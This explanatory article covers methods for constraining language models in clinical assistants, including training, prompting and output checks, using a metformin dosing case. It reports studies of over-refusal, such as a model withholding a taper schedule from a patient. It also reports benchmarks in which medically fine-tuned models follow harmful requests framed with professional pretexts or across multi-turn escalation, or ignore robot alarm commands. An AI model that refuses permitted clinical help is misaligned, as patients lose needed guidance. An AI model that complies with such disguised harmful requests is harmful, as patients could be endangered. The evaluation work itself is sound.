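# Methods for constraining language models in high-stakes clinical use

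## Where a rule can be placed in a clinical assistant

A clinical assistant is software that uses a language model to read or write medical documents. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue the text it receives. Hospitals use these assistants mainly to draft notes, answer questions about guidelines, extract data from records and write to patients. The American Medical Association reported in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) that 81 percent of US physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38 percent in 2023.

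For note drafting, an "ambient" tool records the consultation, transcribes it and passes the transcript to a model, which writes a note for the physician to correct and sign. The main appeal is saving time. At Jefferson Health, a hospital group in the Philadelphia area, users of ambient AI closed their charts up to 39 percent faster, according to Bruce (2026), in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*. More physicians use AI for questions about the literature than for writing notes. *Physicians' AI use doubles in 3 years*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that in the AMA survey 39 percent of physicians use AI to summarise research and standards of care, 30 percent to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28 percent to summarise charts, and 19 percent to draft replies to messages patients send through the clinic's online portal.

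Data extraction is less visible. For example, a report on a stroke operation describes in free text which artery the surgeon reopened, while a registry has a separate field for that fact. Clinicians usually read drafted messages before they go out, but some assistants answer patients directly. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of one at UC San Diego Health that explains patients' test results to them.

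### Why a fluent error gets through

A language model's wrong sentences have the same grammar and tone as its correct ones, and often the same specific detail, so the reader has no cue to question them. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, argue that this is worse in medicine because patients often lack the expertise to notice a plausible mistake, and because a wrong dose or drug interaction can threaten life. Errors can also cause less obvious harm. A fabricated contraindication could change a prescription, and a wrong cognitive score could change the staging of a dementia, as *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease* (2026) points out.

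A hallucination is output that is false or unsupported by the record or source it should be based on. The cofounder of a clinical AI firm described one case to the medical news site MDedge, in which a history summary read "no known drug allergies" for a patient who had drug allergies. An omission is clinically relevant information missing from the output, as when the summary does not mention the allergies.

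Researchers define these errors differently, which affects any comparison of their results. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) count a sentence in a note as a hallucination when the consultation transcript does not support it, even if it happens to be true. Kim and colleagues count any misleading medical content. Partly because of such differences, published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47 to 61.6 percent, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026). Asgari and colleagues also grade errors by consequence, calling an error "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected. Notes written by people also contain mistakes, averaging at least one error and four omissions each in studies that Asgari and colleagues cite.

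Most hospitals rely on a clinician to catch the model's errors, but the evidence for that safeguard is not encouraging. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), summarised by the clinical reference service epocrates, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, four of which were faulty. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors, and physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) reports that clinicians in live pilots have had to edit nearly every draft before sending it. However, an edit may change only the tone, so it doesn't show that the clinician checked clinical details such as the dose.

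Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it, probably explains part of this. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Even among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The suggestions were bare categories on a rating scale, so the experiment did not test whether fluent prose makes the effect stronger, which *Augmentation or erosion* describes as plausible but untested. Some of the German general-practice trainees interviewed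 for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026) did describe fluent answers as persuasive and a possible source of bias.

Careful checking also takes up time that the assistant was supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers concluded that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing the replies themselves. A hospital that wants both safety and speed therefore has good reason to build some of its rules into the assistant.

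### How a model writes, and where a rule can act

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (2025) describes the model's task as predicting the most probable continuation of the tokens in its prompt, and it does this one token at a time, in a loop. The software feeds in all the text so far. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them or more, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, either the likeliest or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

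p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token keeps some probability, however small.

A model drafting a clinical note may reach the heading "Allergies:" after a consultation in which nobody mentioned allergies. Clinical notes very often continue with "no known drug allergies", so a model trained on them will tend to give "no" a high probability, say 0.7, and "not", as in "not mentioned", a low one. Once the model has written "no", "known drug allergies" is very likely to follow, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Nothing in this token-by-token loop checks the sentence against the facts. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which leaves room for correction, but the same loop produces that reasoning.

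A hospital that wants "not mentioned" in that line can act on the weights, the prompt or the output.

The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model turns the text so far into scores, and therefore how it responds. Fine-tuning changes them by training an existing model further on chosen examples or preferences. A developer might fine-tune on notes in which clinicians wrote "not mentioned" wherever the transcript lacked the information, which would raise the score of "not" in similar situations. The rule then exists as a tendency spread over a very large set of numbers, and its wording isn't stored anywhere in the model.

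The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write. It usually opens with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer places before every conversation. The transcript or record and the user's request follow. The prompt may also include guideline passages that the software has found and added, a step known as retrieval. Asgari and colleagues put the allergy rule in the prompt, telling the model in plain English to return a "not mentioned" marker for anything missing from the transcript. An instruction like this changes the scores by changing the input text, without changing the weights.

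Software outside the model enforces rules on the output. It can act during generation by setting the probability of forbidden tokens to zero (constrained decoding), or it can check the finished text. A validator is ordinary software that accepts or rejects a finished output by fixed rules, while a checking model is a language model that reviews another model's answer before release. For the allergy line, a validator could reject "no known drug allergies" unless the allergy field in the patient's record contains that exact entry.

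Training and prompting both change the probabilities of a model's outputs, but by the formula above, neither can reduce a probability to zero. Software that checks the output can block something outright, but only if it can recognise what it should block.

Researchers group the methods in roughly this way. Kim and colleagues list fine-tuning, prompting and constrained decoding as separate remedies for hallucination. Dong, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding large language models*, contrast training with "guardrails", programs that monitor and filter a trained model's inputs and outputs. In medicine, an input filter can route a patient's message about chest pain to a nurse before the model writes anything. This filter has the same strengths and weaknesses as a check on the output, because it also runs outside the model and depends on what it can recognise.

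### Four kinds of rule

Clinical rules concern format, content, scope or escalation, and the practical difference between them is how much of each rule ordinary software can check.

A format rule sets the form of the output. A hospital may want every diagnosis as a code from a set list, or every medicine written as name, dose, frequency and indication, as Asgari and colleagues' prompts required. Software can check this exactly, for example by looking up E11.9 in the ICD-10, the international list of disease codes. E11.9 stands for type 2 diabetes without complications, but the format check does not establish whether this patient has complications.

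Content rules limit what the output may state, for example "state no dose absent from the formulary" (the hospital's list of approved medicines and doses). If the dose has its own field, the check is exact because the software only compares two entries. Checking free prose is harder because the software must first convert a phrase such as "two tablets with breakfast and one at night" into milligrams. Some content rules have no list to check against. The most important rule in note drafting, "Add nothing that the transcript does not support", is one of these. Asgari and colleagues recruited 50 doctors to measure how well models followed it. Two of them compared each of 12,999 note sentences with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

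Scope rules, which limit what the assistant may do and for whom, require judgement from the start. Suppose a rule forbids giving patients an individual diagnosis. In Tai-Seale and colleagues' study, a patient with a pathology report on several colon polyps asked the assistant how worried to be about them. Defining the terms would not help that patient much, but discussing these particular polyps comes close to a clinical opinion. Wherever the hospital draws the line, it can't enforce it with a word list. A filter for "you have" would block "you have an appointment on Tuesday" and allow "findings like these usually mean cancer". A stricter filter leads to over-refusal, which means withholding information that would have been safe and useful. Physicians also disagree about where the line belongs. Nearly half of those in the AMA survey strongly oppose patients using AI to interpret radiology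 or pathology results at all.

An escalation rule requires the case to be handed to someone else. For example, a patient who reports chest pain must go to emergency care. Recognising the emergency takes judgement, because some patients write "it feels like someone is sitting on me" instead of "chest pain", and "no chest pain since the operation" contains the phrase but doesn't describe an emergency. The next steps can be specified exactly, so once a person or a program has flagged the message, ordinary software can send a fixed text, alert a nurse and confirm that both went out. Clinics also have a practical reason to automate the recognition. Medical assistants or care coordinators typically read incoming messages first, and the practices that serve poorer patients often have too few of them, as *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (2026) explains.

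A person or another model has to apply any rule that needs judgement, and a model adds errors of its own. Dong and colleagues write that Llama Guard, a Meta model that sorts inputs and outputs into user-defined categories, offers no guarantee of reliability because its results depend on how well it understands the categories and how accurately it predicts. A lookup in a code list avoids this problem, although the list can be out of date.

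### Auditability

Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can establish which rule was in force and whether the system applied it in a given case. After an injury, a hospital or a court will want both facts, as well as a record of what the assistant wrote. For example, if the system is auditable enough, a pharmacist investigating an overdose six months later can find out which dose limit the assistant had that day and whether the check ran.

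In the UC San Diego study, Tai-Seale and colleagues published the assistant's prompt, including the instruction to "never invent or assume results not present in the data". But they acknowledge that, apart from some initial reviews by the research team, nobody logged the assistant's answers or searched them systematically for errors, so it is unknown how often the assistant followed the rule. The vendor, Epic, has since built an automated evaluation in which an AI grader scores thousands of simulated conversations and people periodically audit the grader. This provides useful evidence about how the current version tends to behave, but it cannot establish what a particular patient read in July 2025.

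### The metformin case

Some rules look easy to enforce because they set a numeric limit. Metformin is a tablet for type 2 diabetes that US pharmacies dispensed to about 14.4 million people in 2014. In patients with poor kidney function, it raises the risk of lactic acidosis, a build-up of lactic acid in the blood that can kill and often begins with only nonspecific symptoms such as malaise, muscle pain or sleepiness. Prescribers therefore go by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how much fluid the kidneys filter each minute, in millilitres per 1.73 square metres of body surface. A lower eGFR means worse kidney function.

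The current US thresholds date from a safety review by the drug regulator, the FDA (2016), and appear in the label of Cardinal Health's *Metformin Hydrochloride tablets* (2025). Metformin is contraindicated when the eGFR is below 30, and starting it is not recommended when the eGFR is between 30 and 45. If the eGFR of a patient already on the drug falls below 45, the prescriber should weigh the benefits and risks of continuing. If it falls below 30, the prescriber should stop the drug.

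The rule used to be different. Before the FDA's review, American labels relied on blood creatinine, a cruder guide to kidney function. In the European Union, criteria from 2001 ruled out metformin for everyone with moderate or severe kidney impairment, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). A model's training data may well include documents from all these periods.

Suppose a physician asks the assistant whether to renew metformin for a patient with type 2 diabetes. The FDA recommends measuring eGFR at least once a year in anyone taking the drug, so it is normal for a record to hold more than one value. This patient's record shows 48 from last year and 27 from yesterday. On the EMA's scale, 48 is moderate impairment and 27 is severe. The current label allows metformin at 48 and rules it out at 27, while the European criteria of 2001 would have ruled it out even at 48. Both values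 are genuine and recorded under the same name, and an answer based on either would read equally well.

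## Training rules into the model's weights

A developer can try to fine-tune the assistant to answer the metformin question using yesterday's eGFR of 27 rather than last year's 48. The developer collects examples of the behaviour and runs software that adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the model's output closer to them. Supervised fine-tuning uses good answers, direct preference optimization uses pairs of a better and a worse answer, and reinforcement learning uses a grader's scores of the model's own answers. Developers often combine these methods.

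### Learning from good answers

In supervised fine-tuning, each example consists of a prompt and a reference answer that an expert wrote or approved. The software feeds both to the model and records, at each position in the answer, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. From these probabilities it computes the loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

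L_SFT = −Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t of the reference answer, and y_<t is the tokens before it. π_θ is the probability the model assigns with weights θ. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, while a very improbable one adds a lot.

Suppose that after the heading "Allergies:" the model gives "no" a probability of 0.7 and "not" a probability of 0.05, while the reference note has "not mentioned". The token "not" then adds −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. To lower the loss, training raises the score of "not" in proportion to 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and reduces the score of "no" in proportion to 0.7. It can change these scores only by changing the weights that produce them, and the same weights help to produce everything else the model writes. As a result, a few thousand examples can change how the model handles notes it has never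 seen, and training on one task can make the model worse at another.

The loss also weights all tokens equally. A wrong digit in a dose adds no more to the loss than an unexpected synonym of the same probability, so the developer has to include enough doses in the examples and make sure they are right.

### Learning from pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, also shows the model what not to write. Each example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. For the metformin patient, the preferred answer might advise stopping the drug because the latest eGFR is 27, and the rejected one might renew it on the strength of the 48. The loss for one pair is

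L_DPO = −log σ( β · [ log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ] )

and training minimises its average over all pairs. The terms are as follows:

- y_w is the preferred ("winning") answer and y_l the rejected ("losing") one.
- π_θ is the probability of a whole answer under the model in training. π_ref is its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage, usually one that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning.
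- The first logarithm measures how much likelier training has made the preferred answer, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. Their difference is positive when the model has moved in the right direction.
- σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β is a positive number, chosen by the developer, that controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference.

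At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket equals 2 × ln 2, or 1.39. The loss falls to 0.63 with β at 0.1 and to 0.41 with β at 0.5. With a large β, a modest shift is enough to make the loss small, so the model is less likely to drift further from the reference.

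The formula rewards only the gap in likelihood between the two answers, so the loss can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls further. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that the model now writes what the developer wanted.

Hospitals can collect preference pairs easily, since every draft a clinician corrects gives a rejected version and a preferred one. But a model mostly learns tone from corrections that change nothing else.

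In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO) on four kinds of clinical task. They gave two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, supervised fine-tuning with fewer than 5,000 examples each, then applied DPO to the best result. They scored most tasks by F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model flags, and has a maximum of 1.

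| Task | Llama 3, untuned | Llama 3, supervised | Llama 3, then DPO | Mistral, untuned | Mistral, supervised | Mistral, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a urinary infection (F1) | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Open-ended exam questions (correct) | 7% | 28% | 36% | 22% | 33% | 40% |
| Summarise a discharge note (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |
| Choose who answers a message (F1) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.52 or 0.58 | 0.66 |
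| Judge whether a message is urgent (F1) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

(The abstract and the main text disagree on Mistral's supervised score for choosing who answers.)

The infection task requires the passage to describe both white cells in the urine and lower urinary symptoms. Supervised fine-tuning was enough to teach this strict rule, and DPO added nothing. Deciding whether a physician or a medical assistant should answer a message depends on criteria that can't be judged from any single phrase. Supervised fine-tuning helped little on that task, but DPO helped a lot. Savage and colleagues suggest that good examples alone strengthen simple word associations, whereas contrasting examples let the model learn more complex patterns. This is a conjecture, but extra training time is a less likely explanation because they set the length of each run by when the validation error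 stopped falling.

GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries and also graded the results, so part of the improvement may be a closer resemblance to GPT-4's style. A single physician sorted all the patient messages, so accuracy on that task measures agreement with one doctor's judgement. Neither method improved Mistral's recognition of urgent messages, the task closest to an escalation rule.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needed roughly two to four times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning. On one GPU, 1,000 training steps for the summarization task took about 160 minutes with DPO, compared with 50 minutes with supervised fine-tuning.

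### Learning from a grader's scores

Reinforcement learning needs no reference answer. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring answers more likely. The grader is usually another model, because training needs far more scores than clinicians could provide. The grader may apply general written principles, as in the "constitutional AI" method that Anthropic uses for its Claude models, or a rubric from clinicians. A rubric for the metformin question could award points for using the latest eGFR and for stating the threshold, and deduct many points for advising the patient to continue the drug.

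Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common version of the method, compares each answer with the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

where r_i is the score of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all answers to that prompt. If four answers score 8, 6, 6 and 0, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 3, so the values of A are 1.0, 0.33, 0.33 and −1.67. Training makes the first three more likely and the last one much less likely, and a penalty limits how far the model may move from its starting point. If the grader gives all four the same score, every A is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A grader that overlooks the difference between the 48 and the 27 therefore can't teach the model to respect it.

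*SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026) applied supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO to Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The supervised stage used more than 300,000 exam-style questions in Chinese with written-out reasoning, along with examples on ethics and safety. Over two months, 160 physicians from 14 specialties checked the questions and scored the reasoning from 0 to 2 on five criteria. About 95 percent of the items with full records scored only 1 for completeness of information, so a model trained on them may also learn to give incomplete answers.

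The reinforcement stage used about 10,000 adversarial questions, such as requests for prescriptions the model should not write. A reward model scored the answers against medical-ethics criteria and a format requirement.

Ding and colleagues tested SafeMed-R1 on MedSafety, which covers operational matters such as medication safety and the reporting of critical laboratory values, and on MedEthics, which covers subjects such as end-of-life care. It scored 81.3 on MedSafety and 80.7 on MedEthics, against 65.3 and 64.7 for the untuned Qwen3-32B. Most of the gain came from the supervised stage, after which the model scored 78.7 and 80.0. Every published score on these two tests is a multiple of two thirds of a point, which suggests that each test has 150 questions. If so, reinforcement learning added four correct answers on MedSafety and one on MedEthics. The tests cover the same nine safety and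 eleven ethics areas as the training data, so they measure how well the model learned that material more than how it would handle something new.

Resistance to misuse improved less. On MedSafetyBench, a separate set of harmful medical requests, Ding and colleagues report about 3 to 5 percent less unsafe behaviour than in the base model. The average risk score from three judge models, where lower is safer, fell from 1.33 to 1.18 after supervised fine-tuning and to 1.10 after reinforcement learning. A general-purpose model from the same Qwen3 series scored 1.16 without this training.

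The most clinically relevant test used 30 invented cases, each with a medication trap such as a dose unsuited to the patient's kidney function. Two senior clinicians and a pharmacist rated answers from SafeMed-R1 and junior doctors without knowing which was which. Scores for medical correctness did not differ significantly (4.73 against 4.53 out of 5), but for medication safety the model received a median of 5 and the doctors a median of 4. The cases were tidy reconstructions, so the test doesn't show how the model would handle a real record with years of conflicting entries.

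### How medical training can weaken safety training

Most models that a hospital might fine-tune have already had safety training from their developer. They refuse to explain how to poison someone, for example, and respond to talk of suicide with caution. Further training can erode this behaviour, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting, even when the new examples are harmless. The weights that produce a refusal also affect other answers, and the loss for the new task doesn't reward keeping the refusal, so training makes changes that improve the medical answers even if they weaken the refusals.

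Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect outside medicine in *Unforgotten Safety*. They gave Llama 2 7B safety training and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 school mathematics problems, after which it gave unsafe answers to 66.0 percent of harmful requests. The rate was 46.4 percent when they fine-tuned it on computer code instead, and 6.2 percent when they fine-tuned it to label film reviews as positive or negative, so the damage depends heavily on the new task.

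The method that worked best overall could prevent most of the increase in unsafe answers caused by later training. It stores a small set of safety examples along with the scores that the safe model gave to each token, and adds a penalty during later training whenever the new scores move away from the stored ones. With 250 examples, 5 percent of the size of the mathematics set, unsafe answers fell to 0.5 percent. The share of mathematics problems solved dropped from 24.8 to 22.0 percent.

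The cleanest comparison for medical models comes from *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 22 models in Japanese with conversations that start innocently and become harmful over three turns, based on 67 guidelines of the Japan Medical Association. Two judge models scored each reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). Qwen3-8B averaged 5.60, while II-Medical-8B, a medical model fine-tuned from it, averaged 4.50. At 32 billion weights, the scores were 6.40 and 4.85. Liu and colleagues mention forgetting and overfitting to narrow tasks as possible causes, but tested neither. All six medical models they retested in English scored worse than in Japanese, so the use of Japanese doesn't explain the low scores. Across all 22 models, the median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third, so a test with single questions would have made them look much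 safer than they were.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, found a much larger effect in one model and apparently the opposite effect in another. Their benchmark, MedHarm, contains 1,100 requests for help with harms such as covert poisoning or lethal overdose, many written in the language of a clinician or forensic expert. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's finished chat model, gave unsafe answers to 1.6 percent of these requests. UltraMedical, a medical model fine-tuned from it, gave them to 61.2 percent. Aloe-Beta, another medical model in the Llama 3.1 family, gave unsafe answers to 23.9 percent, which Li and colleagues count as an improvement of 35.8 points.

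However, the two comparisons use different baselines. Aloe-Beta's is the raw Llama-3.1-8B, which lacks Meta's chat and safety training and answered 59.7 percent of the requests unsafely. A hospital choosing a model would compare Aloe-Beta with the finished chat model, and Aloe-Beta is 22.3 points worse. It is still far safer than UltraMedical. Li and colleagues credit the safety-focused medical examples in its training data, which fits the finding that a few safety examples can make a model much safer. Medical data alone doesn't determine how safe a model is either, because a third model fine-tuned from the same chat model answered only 4.8 percent of the requests unsafely.

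*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) seems to contradict these results. Nakao and Takemoto put 72 models in charge of a simulated robot in a patient's room and gave each one 270 harmful commands, such as telling it to ignore an emergency alarm that was sounding. Across 14 pairs of a medical model and its general-purpose counterpart, medical training made no significant difference overall (p = 0.451), and 7 of the 14 medical models broke fewer rules than their counterparts. UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts and Aloe models were less safe, which is the opposite of the MedHarm headline figures.

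For Aloe, the contradiction comes mostly from the choice of baseline. Nakao and Takemoto appear to have compared it with finished chat models, and Aloe-Beta also does worse than a finished chat model on MedHarm. The version of Aloe-Beta built on Qwen2.5 does slightly worse, with 22.6 percent unsafe answers against the chat model's 20.7 percent.

The MedHarm and robot results for UltraMedical do conflict, although the versions tested overlap only in part, since the robot study included models built on Llama 3 as well as Llama 3.1. The tasks also differ. A dangerous answer on MedHarm requires pharmacological knowledge, which medical training supplies, but ignoring an alarm does not. The most likely explanation is that the Llama models had little safety to lose in the robot test. Each of the 17 Llama models carried out or otherwise went along with more than 60 percent of the harmful commands,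 although the Llama chat model refuses nearly everything on MedHarm. Fine-tuned models may also issue fewer valid robot commands and so happen to do less harm. Nobody has yet checked these explanations by running both tests on the same set of models.

These benchmarks measure deliberate misuse, which is rare in a tool that only drafts notes. None of them tests whether a model that stops refusing harmful requests also becomes worse at, for example, directing patients with chest pain to emergency care. Still, the results are a good reason to rerun every safety test after medical fine-tuning and to compare the results with those of the model the hospital would otherwise have used.

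### Over-refusal

Safety training can also make models refuse harmless requests. Alssum and colleagues found this side effect with the stored safety examples that protected their models. In a harder version of the experiment, with harmful examples mixed into the new training data, refusals of harmless prompts that looked dangerous rose from 1.3 to 14.4 percent on the mathematics task. Nakao and Takemoto found no such trade-off across their 72 models as a whole, but within the Claude and Gemini families, models that obeyed fewer harmful commands tended to refuse harmless commands more often.

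In medicine, a refusal can itself cause harm. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), experts therefore rate both inappropriate actions and failures to take appropriate ones. *IatroBench* (2026) was designed around the same distinction. Its author, a physician, wrote 60 scenarios in which good clinical advice often resembles something that safety training discourages, and registered the hypotheses before collecting the main data. In each of 22 matched pairs, the same case appears once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's.

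One pair concerns benzodiazepines, sedatives that can cause fatal withdrawal if someone stops them too quickly. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, the family doctor won't prescribe the drug, and the next psychiatric appointment is six weeks away. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a psychiatrist a schedule for gradually reducing the dose, but told the patient to seek professional help.

Across five models, answers to patients scored 0.38 points worse for omissions than answers to doctors, on a scale where a blank answer scores 4. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the five models, did this scoring. When Gemini 3 Flash scored the answers, the gap was 0.22. The gap for Opus's answers was 0.65 by its own scoring but 0.06 by Gemini's. Most of the gap in Gemini's scoring came from Llama 4, which also answered doctors poorly, so lack of knowledge may explain much of it.

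Some of this disagreement comes from the scoring rules. Gemini's rubric limited the omission score whenever an answer offered at least one workable next step, and a referral to the emergency department counted as one. Two physicians using the same rubric also found no omission in a refusal to give the patient a schedule.

A checklist of critical actions provides better evidence. When the right action conflicted with typical safety training, models included it 68.9 percent of the time when answering patients and 82.0 percent when answering doctors, a difference of 13.1 points. They included other actions 71.2 and 72.9 percent of the time. If Opus had graded all answers to patients too harshly, the gap should have appeared for both kinds of action. However, the checklist results come from only eight pairs, and Opus graded those as well.

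The models probably tell doctors more in these situations, but the cause is unclear because the questions differ in wording and in what they ask for, as well as in who is asking. The author had predicted that models with more intensive safety training would show larger gaps, but found no such relationship (a rank correlation of 0.10). With five models, however, only a nearly perfect correlation would have been detectable. It is also uncertain whether the patient would have been better off with the schedule, because no independent expert has confirmed the benchmark's ten-day reference schedule and the FDA recommends a gradual reduction adapted to the individual.

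There are good reasons to be careful with users whose identity is unknown. A model that receives only text can't check whether the person typing is a psychiatrist, and if the claim unlocks more detail, anyone can make it. About 40 percent of the MedHarm requests use a professional or forensic pretext for this reason. A real doctor can also examine the patient, look up missing results and notice when an answer is wrong. *IatroBench* includes six scenarios in which caution is correct. In one, a person asks for a specific insulin dose without giving their correction factor (how much a unit of insulin lowers their blood sugar), so answering with a number would be unsafe whatever the person's credentials.

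Hospital software identifies users when they log in, so it can give the model a user's verified role. This is an advantage over public chatbots, where the model has to infer the role from the user's wording.

Newer training methods aim for something between full compliance and flat refusal. *IatroBench* points to "safe completion", which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2025. This method applies the safety test to the answer instead of the request, so the model can give as much help as is safe and leave out only the dangerous part. Ding and colleagues set a similar goal for SafeMed-R1, which is meant to explain why a request is unsafe and offer an alternative in line with guidelines. A model can be both safe and helpful, at least on MedHarm, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave almost no unsafe answers and still scored 96.2 out of 100 for safe helpfulness, which measures whether an answer offers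 useful guidance without the harmful details.

If a patient taking metformin asks about an eGFR of 27, a model trained to refuse would only tell them to speak to their doctor. A model trained to give safe completions would also explain that the US label rules out metformin below 30, advise them to contact the prescriber promptly, and list the symptoms that need emergency care. It would leave the choice of a replacement drug to the clinician.

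### Metformin: a threshold without a location

A developer could train the metformin rule into a model with any of these methods, and the model might then answer every test question correctly. But the developer can't read the threshold of 30 in the weights, so the only practical way to check it is to ask the model questions. Those questions would have to cover values of 29, 30 and 31, patients starting the drug and patients already taking it, and records that list the old result after the new one. Correct answers would show that the model handles these cases, but it could still fail on a record with an unusual layout.

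The infection task suggests how well a model can learn a simple rule. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama 3 reached an F1 score of 0.98 on 200 test passages, or about four mistakes if half the passages describe an infection. That is impressive for a small model, but ordinary software that compares 27 with 30 makes no mistakes once it has the right number.

Changing the rule also takes a lot of work. When the FDA replaced the creatinine limits with eGFR thresholds in 2016, a hospital that had trained the old rule into its model would have had to find the examples that taught it, write new ones and retrain the model. It would then have had to repeat all its tests, not just those for metformin, because the same weights serve every task. Even then, the model might give the old limits in response to an unusual question, because the new training doesn't erase what it first learned from documents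 containing them.

Training a small model takes little computing time, about one to three hours per 1,000 steps in the slower runs of Savage and colleagues. The need for expert time is a bigger constraint, and SafeMed-R1 involved 160 physicians. A hospital that rents a closed model from a vendor may not be able to retrain it. One that fine-tunes an open model has to repeat the work whenever it moves to a newer base model.

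## Giving rules and guidelines in the prompt

A hospital that can't retrain its model, or doesn't want to repeat the training for every new version, can write its rules in the system prompt. For metformin, two sentences might be enough: "Use the most recent eGFR. If it is below 30, advise stopping metformin." The software places these instructions before every request and can add the relevant page of the drug label.

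### How an instruction changes the answer

An instruction in the system prompt only adds to the text from which the model computes its scores. The model has no separate list of rules that it must obey. Developers train their models to give the system prompt priority over later messages, but this priority is also a learned tendency.

In the allergy example, the model gave "no" a probability of 0.7 and "not" a probability of 0.05. Suppose an instruction to write "not mentioned" raises the score of "not" by 6 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The exponential of 6 is about 403, so the probability of "not" becomes

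0.05 × 403 / (0.05 × 403 + 0.95) ≈ 0.955

and that of "no" falls to 0.033. If the software draws tokens at random, about one such note in thirty will still start with "no". If it always picks the likeliest token, this particular note comes out right every time. In another note, however, an old letter containing "no known drug allergies" may raise the score of "no" as well, and then the instruction may not be enough.

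The great advantage of a written instruction is that anyone can read it. A pharmacist can check the threshold in a system prompt without knowing how a language model works. The hospital can also change the instruction the same day, even with a closed model that it rents. A change like the FDA's in 2016 would mean editing a sentence or two. If the hospital keeps every version with its dates, an investigator can look up which limit the assistant had on a given day.

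Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, suggest that clinicians record the main versions of a prompt and the outputs each version produced. They also warn that minor changes in wording can markedly alter the output. A prompt therefore needs to be tested again after even a one-line edit, and also when the vendor supplies a new model.

### Instructions against known errors

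One way to test how much an instruction can achieve is to collect a model's errors, write a prompt that warns against them and ask the same questions again. Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) did this in *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, a study of patients learning to care for a wound after skin cancer surgery. In the study, 73 patients practised a 14-step procedure on a mock wound and could ask questions of a voice assistant that a researcher operated behind the scenes. They asked 171 questions, such as "Is this the tape?" Of the 160 that needed a response, 67 depended on information that wasn't in the written procedure, such as which object the patient was holding.

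The researchers then gave the 171 questions to seven language models as text. An answer counted as an error if it was wrong, assumed something the model couldn't see, moved to a later step too early, missed the question or ignored what the patient had already done. The mean error rate was 68 percent when the models had only general instructions and the dialogue. It was 63 percent when the prompt also contained the full procedure, and 55 percent when it contained a four-page aftercare handout as well.

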